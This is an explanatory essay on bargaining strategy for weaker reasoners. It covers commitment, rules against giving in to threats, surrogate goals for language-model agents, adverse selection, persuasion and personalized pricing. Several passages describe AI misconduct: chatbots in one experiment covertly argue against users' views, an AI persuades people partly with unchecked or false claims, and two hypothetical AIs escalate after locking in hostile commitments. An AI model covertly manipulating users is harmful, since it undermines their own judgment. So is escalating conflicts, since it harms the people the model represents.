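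People most often back a commitment by staking their reputation on it, but this tends to favor the larger party. A company can tell a customer that if it made an exception for one person, it would have to make one for everyone. The customer, who may deal with the company once and in private, has no similar reason to hold firm.

Timing matters because both sides may commit. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, with each offer final once signed. If their letters cross with incompatible offers, there is no sale. Someone known to be out of reach has an advantage, because the other side's letter can't arrive in time to stop them from committing. But leaving town after the other side has committed to a threat doesn't help.

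### When the other side sees the commitment imperfectly

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of moving first. We can see why in Conitzer's game from the first section (Row's payoff is listed first).

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If Row visibly plays Down first, Column answers with Right and Row earns 2. Suppose instead that Column sees Row's move correctly only 99 percent of the time. If Column is certain that Row will play Down, it will treat any sighting of Up as a mistake and play Right anyway. Row could then earn 3 by playing Up. Column can work this out, so it can't stay certain that Row will play Down. The only equilibrium without randomizing is Up and Left, where each player earns 1.

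van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. In this example, there is also an equilibrium in which Row plays Down 99 percent of the time. Column plays Right whenever it sees Down, and about 49 percent of the time when it sees Up. Row averages 1.99, nearly as much as with perfect observation. The occasional Up gives Column a reason to take what it sees seriously. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that, apart from special cases that depend on exact payoffs, small noise leaves at least one of the original outcomes nearly intact, even with many players.

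However, real players may not find the favorable equilibrium. In *Loss of Commitment*, Schlag and Oechsler compared several models of how players learn or evolve in Bagwell's example. Play typically settled on the outcome where commitment has no value, even as the noise approached zero.

According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, a small cost of observing Row's move can undermine commitment as much as noise does. Column won't pay to check a move it is already sure of, so Row can again switch to Up unnoticed. But commitment regains its value in models where players sometimes choose badly. One explanation is that checking is worthwhile if Row might have made a mistake, so a weaker reasoner may benefit from a reputation for occasional errors.

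Prediction can replace observation if the predictor acts on its forecast. Row gets 2 from Down if Column foresees it and 0 if not, while Row gets 1 from Up if Column foresees it and 3 if not. By the threshold formula in the previous section, Down is better when Column forecasts correctly more than three quarters of the time. At 99 percent accuracy, Row gets 1.98 on average from Down and 1.02 from Up, even though nothing binds Row to Down. But Bagwell's problem returns if Column is so sure of Row's habits that it dismisses a forecast of Up as an error. Forecasts protect Row's commitment only if Column would act differently when Row's plans changed.

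A device that changes Row's own payoffs is more reliable. If Row would forfeit 2 by playing Up, Down is Row's better move whatever Column does. Column then needs to know about the forfeit but doesn't have to observe Row's move.

### Why replace judgment with a rule?

A *bright-line rule* is a fixed rule with a clear trigger, such as "I never buy anything at the door", that a person applies without weighing each case. A persuasive seller can influence a householder's judgment of an offer, but can't argue about whether the seller is at the door.

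A bright-line rule can protect against small concessions that add up. Suppose a client keeps asking a freelancer for unpaid extra work, and each refusal costs the freelancer 60 dollars' worth of goodwill. A client who can predict this keeps each request to 50 dollars' worth of work. Agreeing always costs less than refusing, but after 20 requests the freelancer has given away 1,000 dollars' worth of work. A rule of charging for all extra work costs 60 dollars' worth of goodwill at the first refusal, and nothing more if the client then stops asking.

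Schelling describes the same tactic in conflicts where one side can respond only on a large scale. Its opponent can advance in steps too small to provoke that response. The remedy is to attach a small penalty to each step. A small penalty is also a more believable threat, because carrying it out does little harm to the side imposing it.

#### Time inconsistency

A player who makes the best choice on every occasion can do worse than one who follows a rule. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody build houses. Once houses are there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build. A law against building would have prevented both the houses and the expense of protecting them.

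Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, and the policymaker wants to minimize the square of inflation plus eight times unemployment. Whatever people expect, raising inflation slightly from x increases the first term by 2x per point and reduces the second by 8 × 0.5 = 4. The policymaker therefore chooses 2 percent, where these effects balance. People learn to expect 2 percent, so unemployment stays at its normal rate despite the inflation. A binding rule of zero inflation would give the same unemployment without the inflation.

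This problem, *time inconsistency*, can arise even when forecasters are imperfect and not hostile. Kydland and Prescott point out that the public only needs to predict policy partially. Before a levee exists, the home builders can guess that the government will build it.

#### Limited competence

The economist Ronald Heiner argued in 1983 that people with limited competence can gain by giving up options they would use badly. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the condition for keeping an option:

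r/w > [(1 − π)/π] × (ℓ/g).

Here π is the probability that it is the right time to use the option, r is the probability that the person uses it when they should, and w is the probability that they use it when they shouldn't. The gain from using it at the right time is g, and the loss from using it at the wrong time is ℓ.

Suppose one in ten doorstep offers is a bargain worth 100 dollars to the householder, and each of the rest would lose them 50. The householder gains on average only if they accept bargains at more than 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 times the rate at which they accept bad offers. If they accept 90 percent of the bargains and 10 percent of the bad offers, the ratio is 9 and they gain an average of 4.50 dollars per offer. If sellers learn which pitches work and get the householder to accept 30 percent of the bad offers, the ratio falls to 3 and the householder loses an average of 4.50 dollars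 per offer. Never buying at the door is then better, even though the householder still recognizes bargains as well as before.

Langlois also considers an all-purpose action that yields the same reward in every situation. If matching the situation yields 3, failing to match it yields 0 and the all-purpose action yields 2, a person should try to match only if they would succeed more than two thirds of the time. The all-purpose action is the maximin choice. People may therefore behave predictably both when their surroundings hardly change and when their surroundings change too fast to follow.

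#### Personal rules

The other side may also know when a person's resolve is weakest. The psychiatrist George Ainslie studied how preferences reverse when a reward comes close. Suppose someone values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A week ahead, a reward of 11 on the seventh day is worth 11/8, or about 1.4, and a reward of 20 on the eighth day is worth 20/9, or about 2.2, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. But on the seventh day, the smaller reward is worth 11 and the larger one only 10. A seller who times an offer for that day can get the person to abandon a plan they sincerely made a week earlier.

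A *personal rule* makes today's choice a precedent for later ones. If the person expects to repeat today's choice on the same day in each of the next two weeks, the three smaller rewards are worth 13.1 in total and the three larger ones 13.5, so waiting becomes more attractive. The rule works only while the person believes that a lapse today makes later lapses likely. *Willpower and Personal Rules* analyzes how people undermine such rules by misremembering their lapses or explaining them away, and also covers the opposite failure, in which people keep to rigid rules even when this does them great harm.

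### What a bright line costs

A rule with a clear trigger sometimes gives the wrong answer. The householder who never buys at the door misses every bargain, and the home buyer with a fixed limit loses some good houses.

The other side can also push right up to a limit it knows about. A seller who would have accepted 12,000 dollars will ask for 16,000 if they know that is the buyer's limit. Someone who refuses to pay fees above 5 percent can expect many fees of 4.9 percent. A limit of zero, such as allowing no unpaid extras, leaves no room for this, but it is also the least flexible.

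The two sides may also disagree about whether an event triggers a commitment. Schelling points out that a skillful opponent can argue people out of their commitments by showing that a term such as "productivity" has several meanings. In 1950, the American agency running the Marshall Plan for Europe's postwar recovery announced that countries with sound policies would get more aid and others less. But it hadn't set the amounts they would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it kept its word.

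Schelling recommends tying penalties to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. This leaves less to argue about but also penalizes people who carry weapons harmlessly. A weaker reasoner should usually accept some errors of this kind, because a vague rule invites arguments that the stronger side is likely to win.

### Refusing to pay under threat

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a simple threat. Alice tells Bob that if he doesn't leave the local market, she will spend 100 dollars on negative advertisements about his business. Suppose Bob's departure would be worth 1,000 dollars to her, the advertisements are worth nothing to her in themselves, and she carries out any threat that fails. If Bob gives in with probability q, her average gain from making the threat is

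1,000q − 100(1 − q) = 1,100q − 100,

which is positive whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. To deter her, Bob has to be someone who refuses more than ten times in eleven. A policy of deciding case by case is unlikely to be that firm, which is the argument for a rule.

Kidnappers have to spend a lot before they can demand anything. If Alice had to spend another 200 dollars to make her threat, it would be profitable only if q were above 300/1,100, or about 27 percent. A willingness to refuse that deters kidnapping can therefore fail to deter an extortion email, which costs very little to send.

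A no-ransom policy is hard to keep because the people who decide whether to pay are often those who care most about the victim. Schelling notes that a kidnapper can't collect if nobody can receive the demand. He suggests a law confining the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs, though he concedes that it may be impractical. A ban on paying has the same aim but is easier to evade. Its effect is also hard to measure from reported kidnappings, because a family that plans to pay illegally has a reason not to report the crime.

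The policy also protects a family only if the kidnapper can tell that the family would refuse. Suppose kidnapping is profitable when more than 27 percent of families pay, and 40 percent do. Kidnappers who can't tell families apart will then also target those that would refuse. A kidnapper who predicts well would leave those families alone. The trading system in the previous section was safe from blackmail for the same reason.

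Refusing deters only threats that people make because they expect them to succeed. If the advertisements would bring Alice 150 dollars of new business, she gains 50 by running them whatever Bob's policy is. Schelling distinguishes a statement like hers, which only describes what she already has a reason to do, from a threat she would rather not carry out. If the advertisements would cost Bob 500 dollars, paying her 100 not to run them would leave both better off, but his rule forbids it. The rule also doesn't deter someone who wants to hurt Bob for its own sake, or who committed to the threat before learning of the rule.

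### When both sides rush to commit

Rules against giving in can also conflict with each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and neither can back down. Each had a motive to commit before learning more, because a player who waits may have to adapt to the other's commitment.

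It isn't clear that cleverer players would avoid commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could resist the pressure of such a race by committing before it simulated the other side. In April 2025, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped the proposal might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from becoming a disaster.

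In the demand game, accepting greedy demands only some of the time can limit the damage from disagreements about what is fair. Suppose two players divide 10 dollars, and one thinks 5.50 is its fair share while the other thinks an even split is fair. If the second player accepts the demand for 5.50 nine times in ten, the first player still earns less on average than by asking for 5, and the disagreement leads to a breakdown one time in ten instead of every time.

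Commitments that may not hold are also less dangerous. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, players can try to commit before negotiating, but the commitment may not bind them. As their power to commit shrinks toward zero, every equilibrium approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains.

### Making failed threats less harmful

A *surrogate goal* reduces the harm from a carried-out threat without weakening the threatener's bargaining position. Bob lets an AI delegate decide for him and has it treat Alice burning 100 dollars as just as bad as Alice spending 100 dollars on negative advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead of running the advertisements. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the delegate refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Unlike a rule of never giving in, this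 doesn't hurt Alice, so she has no reason to rush to commit against it.

Alice has to believe that the delegate cares about both threats equally. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could have the delegate give in slightly less often to threats of advertisements, but the delegate would then also bargain differently with people who have never heard of surrogate goals.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways of giving language models a surrogate goal in 101 scenarios. In one method, the model checks for a threat against the surrogate goal, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context. This method had the fewest side effects and worked about as well as training the model on examples. Both did far better than a simple instruction. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, now an old model.

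Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are agreements that leave every player at least as well off however the original game would have gone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on a version of Chicken with these payoffs:

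| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Dare** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If the players agreed to make crashes milder, say −2 each, both would dare more often. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that each dares would rise from 1/6 to 2/5, and each player's average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement instead moves every payoff halfway toward 5:

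| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **Dare** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

Each player's choices compare as they did before, so neither has a reason to play differently. The mixed equilibrium now gives each player 3.83. The players don't have to agree on who would have won the original game, because no outcome is worse for either of them.

This is possible because the original game also has an action, Concede, that gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never normally choose it, but it produces a total of 8 to share. Each player writes down Dare or Swerve, and they reveal their choices and then do what the agreement specifies. If the first wrote Dare and the second wrote Swerve, the second concedes and the first transfers 3 to the second, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both wrote Dare, they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise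 both swerve.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a similar approach for programs that bargain on people's behalf. Each program keeps its usual demand but includes a renegotiation rule. When two such programs would otherwise clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both.

These schemes work only if agreements are enforceable and the players agree on which improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. They found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements possible in many more games. Payments also tended to make choosing among the improvements harder, because they can shift gains from one player to the other. A player might therefore still try to commit first to the improvement it prefers.

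## When is refusing to engage the best defense?

A player that refuses to deal gets its *outside option*, which is whatever it would have without this counterpart. This was a gain of zero for the used-car buyer, and for a worker with a second job offer, it is that job. A weaker reasoner should stay out when it expects less from the deal than from its outside option. Forming that expectation is hard because a better-informed counterpart chooses which deals to offer or accept, so its willingness to deal is evidence about the deal's value.

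### A fair-looking bid that loses money

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reprints a problem by Samuelson and Bazerman. Company A wants to buy Company T, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. Each T share is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 under its present management, and would be worth 50 percent more under A. A must bid before anyone knows the project's outcome. T will know the outcome when it answers, and it will accept any bid that is at least what the shares are worth to it.

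T accepts a bid of 60 dollars a share only if the shares are worth 60 or less to it. Those shares are worth 30 to T on average and 45 to A, so A loses an average of 15 dollars a share when its bid succeeds. Any successful bid B up to 100 buys shares worth an average of 3B/4 to A and so loses B/4 on average, which means A should bid nothing. Most people instead reason that the shares are worth 50 to T on average, and so 75 to A, and expect a bid of 60 to gain 15.

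A's own ignorance does no harm here. If T also had to answer before the result came in, it would accept 60 for shares worth an average of 50 to it, and A would gain 15.

The problem is a version of the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), where only the owners know the quality of their cars. Suppose each car is worth between 0 and 2 to its owner, with all values equally likely, and one and a half times as much to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, only owners of cars worth p or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. No car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner. This problem, in which one side loses because the other deals only when it suits them, is called *adverse selection*.

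People find this hard to see. In Samuelson and Bazerman's experiment, over 90 percent of participants made a positive bid, and most bid between 50 and 75 dollars. Thaler also describes 69 business students who played 20 rounds for money and saw the result after each one. Five learned to bid a dollar or less.

*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2007) replaced the seller with face-down cards, so participants had no opponent to misjudge. They still bid too much. But when the same options were presented as plain lotteries, about 80 percent chose correctly. A bidder can reframe the choice this way before making an offer by writing down what the item would be worth on average if the other side said yes.

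That calculation doesn't always favor staying out. Charness and Levin also used values from 20 to 119. A buyer whose bid of B is accepted then gains about 15 − B/4 on average, which is positive for bids below 60, and the best bid is 40. A buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals about the value would bid about 62.50 and lose money on average.

Ignoring what acceptance reveals can also make a buyer bid too low. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which a company was worth between 0.50 and 1.00 to its owner. The best bid was 1.00, which always succeeds. Buyers who overlook that a higher bid also brings in more valuable companies would be expected to bid 0.81, and the actual bids were even lower.

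Language models make the mistake too. In an auction for something worth the same to everyone, the highest bidder has usually overestimated its value. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) ran such auctions with language models, and the winner lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven.

### Betting against a better forecaster

The case for refusing a pure bet is stronger because the bet creates no gain to share. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, and a forecaster offers to bet against it at even money. By their own estimate, they would gain an average of $0.20 per dollar bet by accepting.

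Now suppose the forecaster's private information is right 80 percent of the time, and it offers this bet only when that information points against the event. The probability that the information points against the event but the event happens anyway is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability that it correctly points against the event is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Given the offer, the event's chance is therefore 0.12/0.44, or about 27 percent, and accepting loses an average of about 45 cents per dollar bet.

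Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the *no-trade theorem* in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. The theorem applies to traders who dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already made every trade that benefits them all. If they then receive private information, it can't lead them to a new trade as long as everyone's willingness to trade is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

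In one example, Ann and Ben consider a one-dollar bet at even money. Ann's chance of winning depends on a hidden number, and each learns something about that number.

| Hidden number | Probability | Ann's chance of winning | What Ann learns | What Ben learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
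| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the number is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, and Ben knows that it is 2 or 3. This gives each of them a two in three chance of winning, so both want to bet.

But Ben would refuse if the number were 1. If Ann had learned "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, she could conclude that the number was 2, where she usually loses, so she would refuse. Ben, who has learned "2 or 3", can therefore infer from Ann's acceptance that the number is 3. Ann can also infer that it is 3 by reasoning the same way from the other end of the table. At 3 their chances are even, so any dislike of risk is enough to make both decline.

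Thinking only one step ahead wouldn't have saved Ann. Ben's own information would lead him to accept the bet whether the number was 3 or 4, so she would learn nothing from his acceptance and would still bet. Someone who declines all such bets gets the same result as the full chain of reasoning without having to follow it, and an opponent who reasons further ahead can't take advantage of them.

The theorem doesn't cover deals that have some other purpose. A homeowner may be right to buy fire insurance from a company that forecasts fires far better than they can, because the policy covers a loss the homeowner couldn't afford.

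### Should a weaker reasoner refuse to listen?

Refusing to hear an argument is harder to justify than refusing a bet. A listener who updates correctly can always hear an argument and then do what they would have done without it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) notes that such a listener can't be worse off on average from listening, even when the persuader designs the information.

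In a standard example, a judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and wants to reach the right verdict. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. An incriminated defendant has a one-half probability of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

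The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, though only 30 percent are guilty. Half of the convictions and all of the acquittals are correct, so the judge is right 70 percent of the time. The judge would have been right equally often by acquitting everyone without listening. The prosecutor therefore gets the whole benefit of the investigation, but listening does not leave the judge worse off.

The judge can lose by listening if they update badly. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes *base-rate neglect*, in which a listener gives too little weight to what they knew beforehand. Suppose the judge uses the square root of the prior odds of guilt, about 0.65, instead of the actual odds, 3/7. The prosecutor can then choose an investigation that incriminates about 65 percent of innocent defendants, and the judge will still convict everyone it incriminates. The judge convicts about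 76 percent of defendants and is right only 54 percent of the time, which is worse than if they had refused to listen.

A judge who underreacts to evidence is safer than one who overreacts, because if moving only part of the way toward the correct belief is enough to favor conviction, the correct belief favors it too. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* proves that persuasion can't make listeners with a "linear bias" worse off. Whether refusing to listen is a good defense therefore depends on what kind of mistake the listener makes.

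Listening also takes time, and the judge who updates correctly gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, so having to spend even a little time on it would be a reason not to listen. In *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), if listening takes any time or effort, there is an equilibrium in which the listener decides immediately and no persuasion happens. To get a hearing from such a listener, a persuader has to offer more information than the minimum needed to change the decision.

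### Arguments one can't assess

Scott Alexander defends ignoring some arguments in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He once read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. After reading other eccentrics, whose theories all seemed practically proven but contradicted one another, he decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what professors of archaeology believe.

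How much a convincing argument should sway a listener depends on how often true claims come with one, compared with how often false claims do. If a listener would be convinced by the case for 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, being convinced should triple the odds that the claim is true. If a persuader can make 90 percent of false claims convincing too, being convinced should not change the odds.

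Refusing to listen makes sense for people who know that a brilliant argument would sway them even if they tried to give it no weight. This is consistent with the guarantee for listeners who update correctly, because someone who can give the argument no weight loses only time by hearing it.

Alexander accepts that the policy blocks true arguments as effectively as false ones. He thinks people without the habit are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He trusts his own reasoning in most cases and reserves the policy for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

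Choosing case by case whom to hear also has a drawback, since it can create an echo chamber. In the model in *Memory Manipulation* (2026), this happens because a forgetful listener hears out a manipulative sender only when a first impression already leans far enough one way.

### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table gives each human group's effect, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved ratings.

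| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had weeks to prepare and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. The last row covers the 43 debaters who came back after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

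The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. This is close to Alexander's worry that being convinced is little evidence of truth. However, the experiments measured changes of opinion on policy, so people who changed their minds didn't necessarily adopt a mistaken view.

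People rarely have such conversations by accident. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that argued openly.

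The open conversation moved support for a basic income of 1,500 dollars a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to bring it up more often. The users who did encounter it were still affected far less than people in the open conversation.

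A person can therefore avoid most of the measured effect by declining long conversations meant to persuade them, without giving up chatbots. The covert instructions were deliberately restrained, however, and a company willing to argue harder might have a larger effect. It would also be easier to detect, since even the restrained version led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it.

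### Refusing in part

A weaker reasoner can often refuse the dangerous part of an interaction and keep the rest. Accepting offers only in writing is a common precaution, but it is not much protection by itself, because the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment outperformed coached debaters in conversations that were all in writing. Limiting the AI to replies of about 55 words, sent after about a minute and a half, brought it level with the debaters. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A cautious buyer could limit both by asking for one short written offer and declining to discuss it live.

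Waiting also helps. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They didn't test a delay of a few days, which is what most buyers could manage.

Delay alone does nothing about adverse selection, because a bid of 60 for Company T is just as bad a week later. A *cooling-off period*, during which a buyer can cancel, helps if the buyer can find out the quality in time. If A could return the shares after learning their value, it would keep only those worth between 40 and 60 dollars to T. These are worth 75 to A on average, so A would gain 15 on each share it kept. A could also refuse to name a fixed price and offer 1.2 times whatever the shares turn out to be worth to T. T would always accept, and A would again gain an average of 15. (This works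 only if both sides can verify the value afterward.)

A cap on stakes limits the loss without requiring any judgment about the counterpart. It should apply to the total, since a limit of $100 a bet still allows a loss of $5,000 over fifty bets. Starting with small bets to learn is less reliable, because most of Thaler's business students learned nothing in 20 rounds, and a predictor can lose the small bets on purpose to encourage larger ones.

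### When staying out is too expensive

A poor deal is better than none if the alternative is bad enough. If a household's only alternative to the local water company is bottled water at 200 dollars a month, it is better off paying the company 190 dollars than refusing. A company that can predict this can charge almost 200 dollars.

Refusal can also destroy a service that people need. Akerlof's example is medical insurance for older people, who know more about their health than the insurer does. Suppose four people expect medical bills of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 dollars, and each would pay up to 10 percent more than that for cover. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge the average, 2,500, and the two healthiest refuse. The other two cost 3,500 on average, more than the third will pay, so only the sickest person stays, at 4,000. The other three were right to refuse the prices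 they were offered, even though each would have paid more than their own cover cost.

Insurers also protect themselves by refusing. Akerlof pointed out that this leaves medical insurance least available to those who need it most. In a 1956 American survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. He considered this a major argument for public insurance.

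A counterpart may also be able to make the outside option worse, as Alice did when she threatened Bob with negative advertisements. Someone who compares the deal with the outside option may then find that giving in is better, so they need a rule for threats, fixed in advance, instead of that comparison. Staying out can leave someone worse off even without a threat, for instance when an insurer treats an applicant's silence about their health as a bad sign.

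## Does withholding personal data prevent exploitation?

A weaker reasoner who can't easily walk away can try to become harder to predict. Sellers make predictions mostly from personal data, such as past purchases, location and items viewed. Customers can withhold this data, but how well that protects them depends on what the seller infers from the missing data and on what other people reveal.

### From data to price

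Suppose a food delivery company has no costs. From the records of similar customers, its program estimates an 80 percent chance that a customer will pay 20 dollars for a meal and a 50 percent chance that the customer will pay 30. Charging 20 brings in an average of 16 dollars and charging 30 brings in 15, so the program charges 20. Then it receives data suggesting that the customer can't leave home. If this raises the probabilities to 90 and 70 percent, the averages become 18 and 21, so the program charges 30. The company charges more for the same meal because it has evidence that the customer's alternatives are worse.

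*New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses a similar case as a hypothetical example of *personalized pricing*. Another hypothetical example is a grocery chain that charges a delivery customer more for milk because several children live in the household. A seller can use the same estimates to decide who gets a coupon or which product to show first.

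Nobody outside the companies knows how common it is to set individual prices using personal data. In January 2025, the FTC reported that grocers, clothing companies and others used intermediaries to tailor online prices to shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in their carts. The agency's current chairman has called that report rushed and said the agency should have asked the companies directly. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*). Delta, JetBlue and Walmart deny using personal data to set individual prices, and Target says it doesn't use such data to raise them.

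The NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* describes a study that found Instacart charging some shoppers as much as 23 percent more than others for the same item from the same store at the same time. That difference alone doesn't show that withholding personal data would have protected the shoppers who were charged more, because a company can also test prices by showing them to shoppers at random, which requires no personal data.

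The clearest public examples involve location. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a reporter who changed his browser's location and found that the same New York hotel rooms cost more for customers in San Francisco than for customers in Phoenix.

### Three buyers

Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and three equally common kinds of buyer value it at 1, 2 and 3. A seller who can't tell them apart can charge 1 and sell to everyone, earning 1 per head, charge 2 and sell to two thirds of them, earning 4/3 per head, or charge 3 and sell to one third, earning 1 per head. The seller charges 2. Buyers who value the product at 3 gain 1 each, which is 1/3 per head across all buyers, and those who value it at 1 go without.

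A seller with perfect predictions charges each buyer exactly what the product is worth to them. Everyone buys, the seller earns 2 per buyer, and the buyers gain nothing.

A seller who can only sort buyers into rough groups may do either more or less harm than one who knows nothing.

| What the seller can tell apart | Prices | Seller's average | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
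| Each buyer's exact value | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All the 1s with half the 2s and half the 3s; everyone else | 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| All the 1s and 3s with half the 2s; everyone else | 3 and 2 | 4/3 | 0 |

Six buyers, two of each kind, are enough to check the third row. The first group has four buyers, who value the product at 1, 1, 2 and 3. The seller earns 4 from this group if it charges either 1 or 2, and 3 if it charges 3. If it breaks the tie in the buyers' favor, it charges 1. (Putting slightly fewer high-value buyers in the group would make 1 strictly the best price.) The other group has two buyers, who value the product at 2 and 3, and the seller charges them 2. Everyone buys, and the buyers get the entire benefit of the extra sales. In the fourth row, the seller charges the large group 3, which again ties for the best price, so the buyers gain nothing and half of them don't buy.

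*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proved that, depending on what a seller knows about buyers, the gains from trade can be divided in any way that respects three limits. Buyers can't lose from the trade, the seller can't earn less than it would by charging everyone the same price, and the total gains can't exceed those from selling to everyone who values the product above its cost. So neither full secrecy nor full disclosure is always best for buyers.

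Individual buyers can't create the good grouping by themselves, though. Someone who values the product at 3 pays 1 in one group and 2 in the other, so everyone wants to be in the cheaper group. Bergemann and colleagues note that buyers would have a reason to misreport their values even to an intermediary trying to help them. A seller who holds the raw data would rather use the exact values, so somebody else has to control the data and release only the groupings.

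### When silence is bad news

The previous section described four people who expect medical bills of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 dollars. Suppose each must now buy insurance and can take a free test that proves their expected cost. The insurer charges each person what it expects to pay for them.

Suppose four people will cost an insurer 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 dollars, and each can prove their cost with a medical test. If nobody shows a test, the insurer charges everyone the average of 2,500. The healthiest person therefore shows theirs and pays 1,000. The average cost of the remaining three is 3,000, so the next healthiest shows a test and pays 2,000. That raises the average to 3,500, so the third person shows a test and pays 3,000. The insurer can then infer that the last person will cost 4,000, so the right to keep a test private protects nobody in this example.

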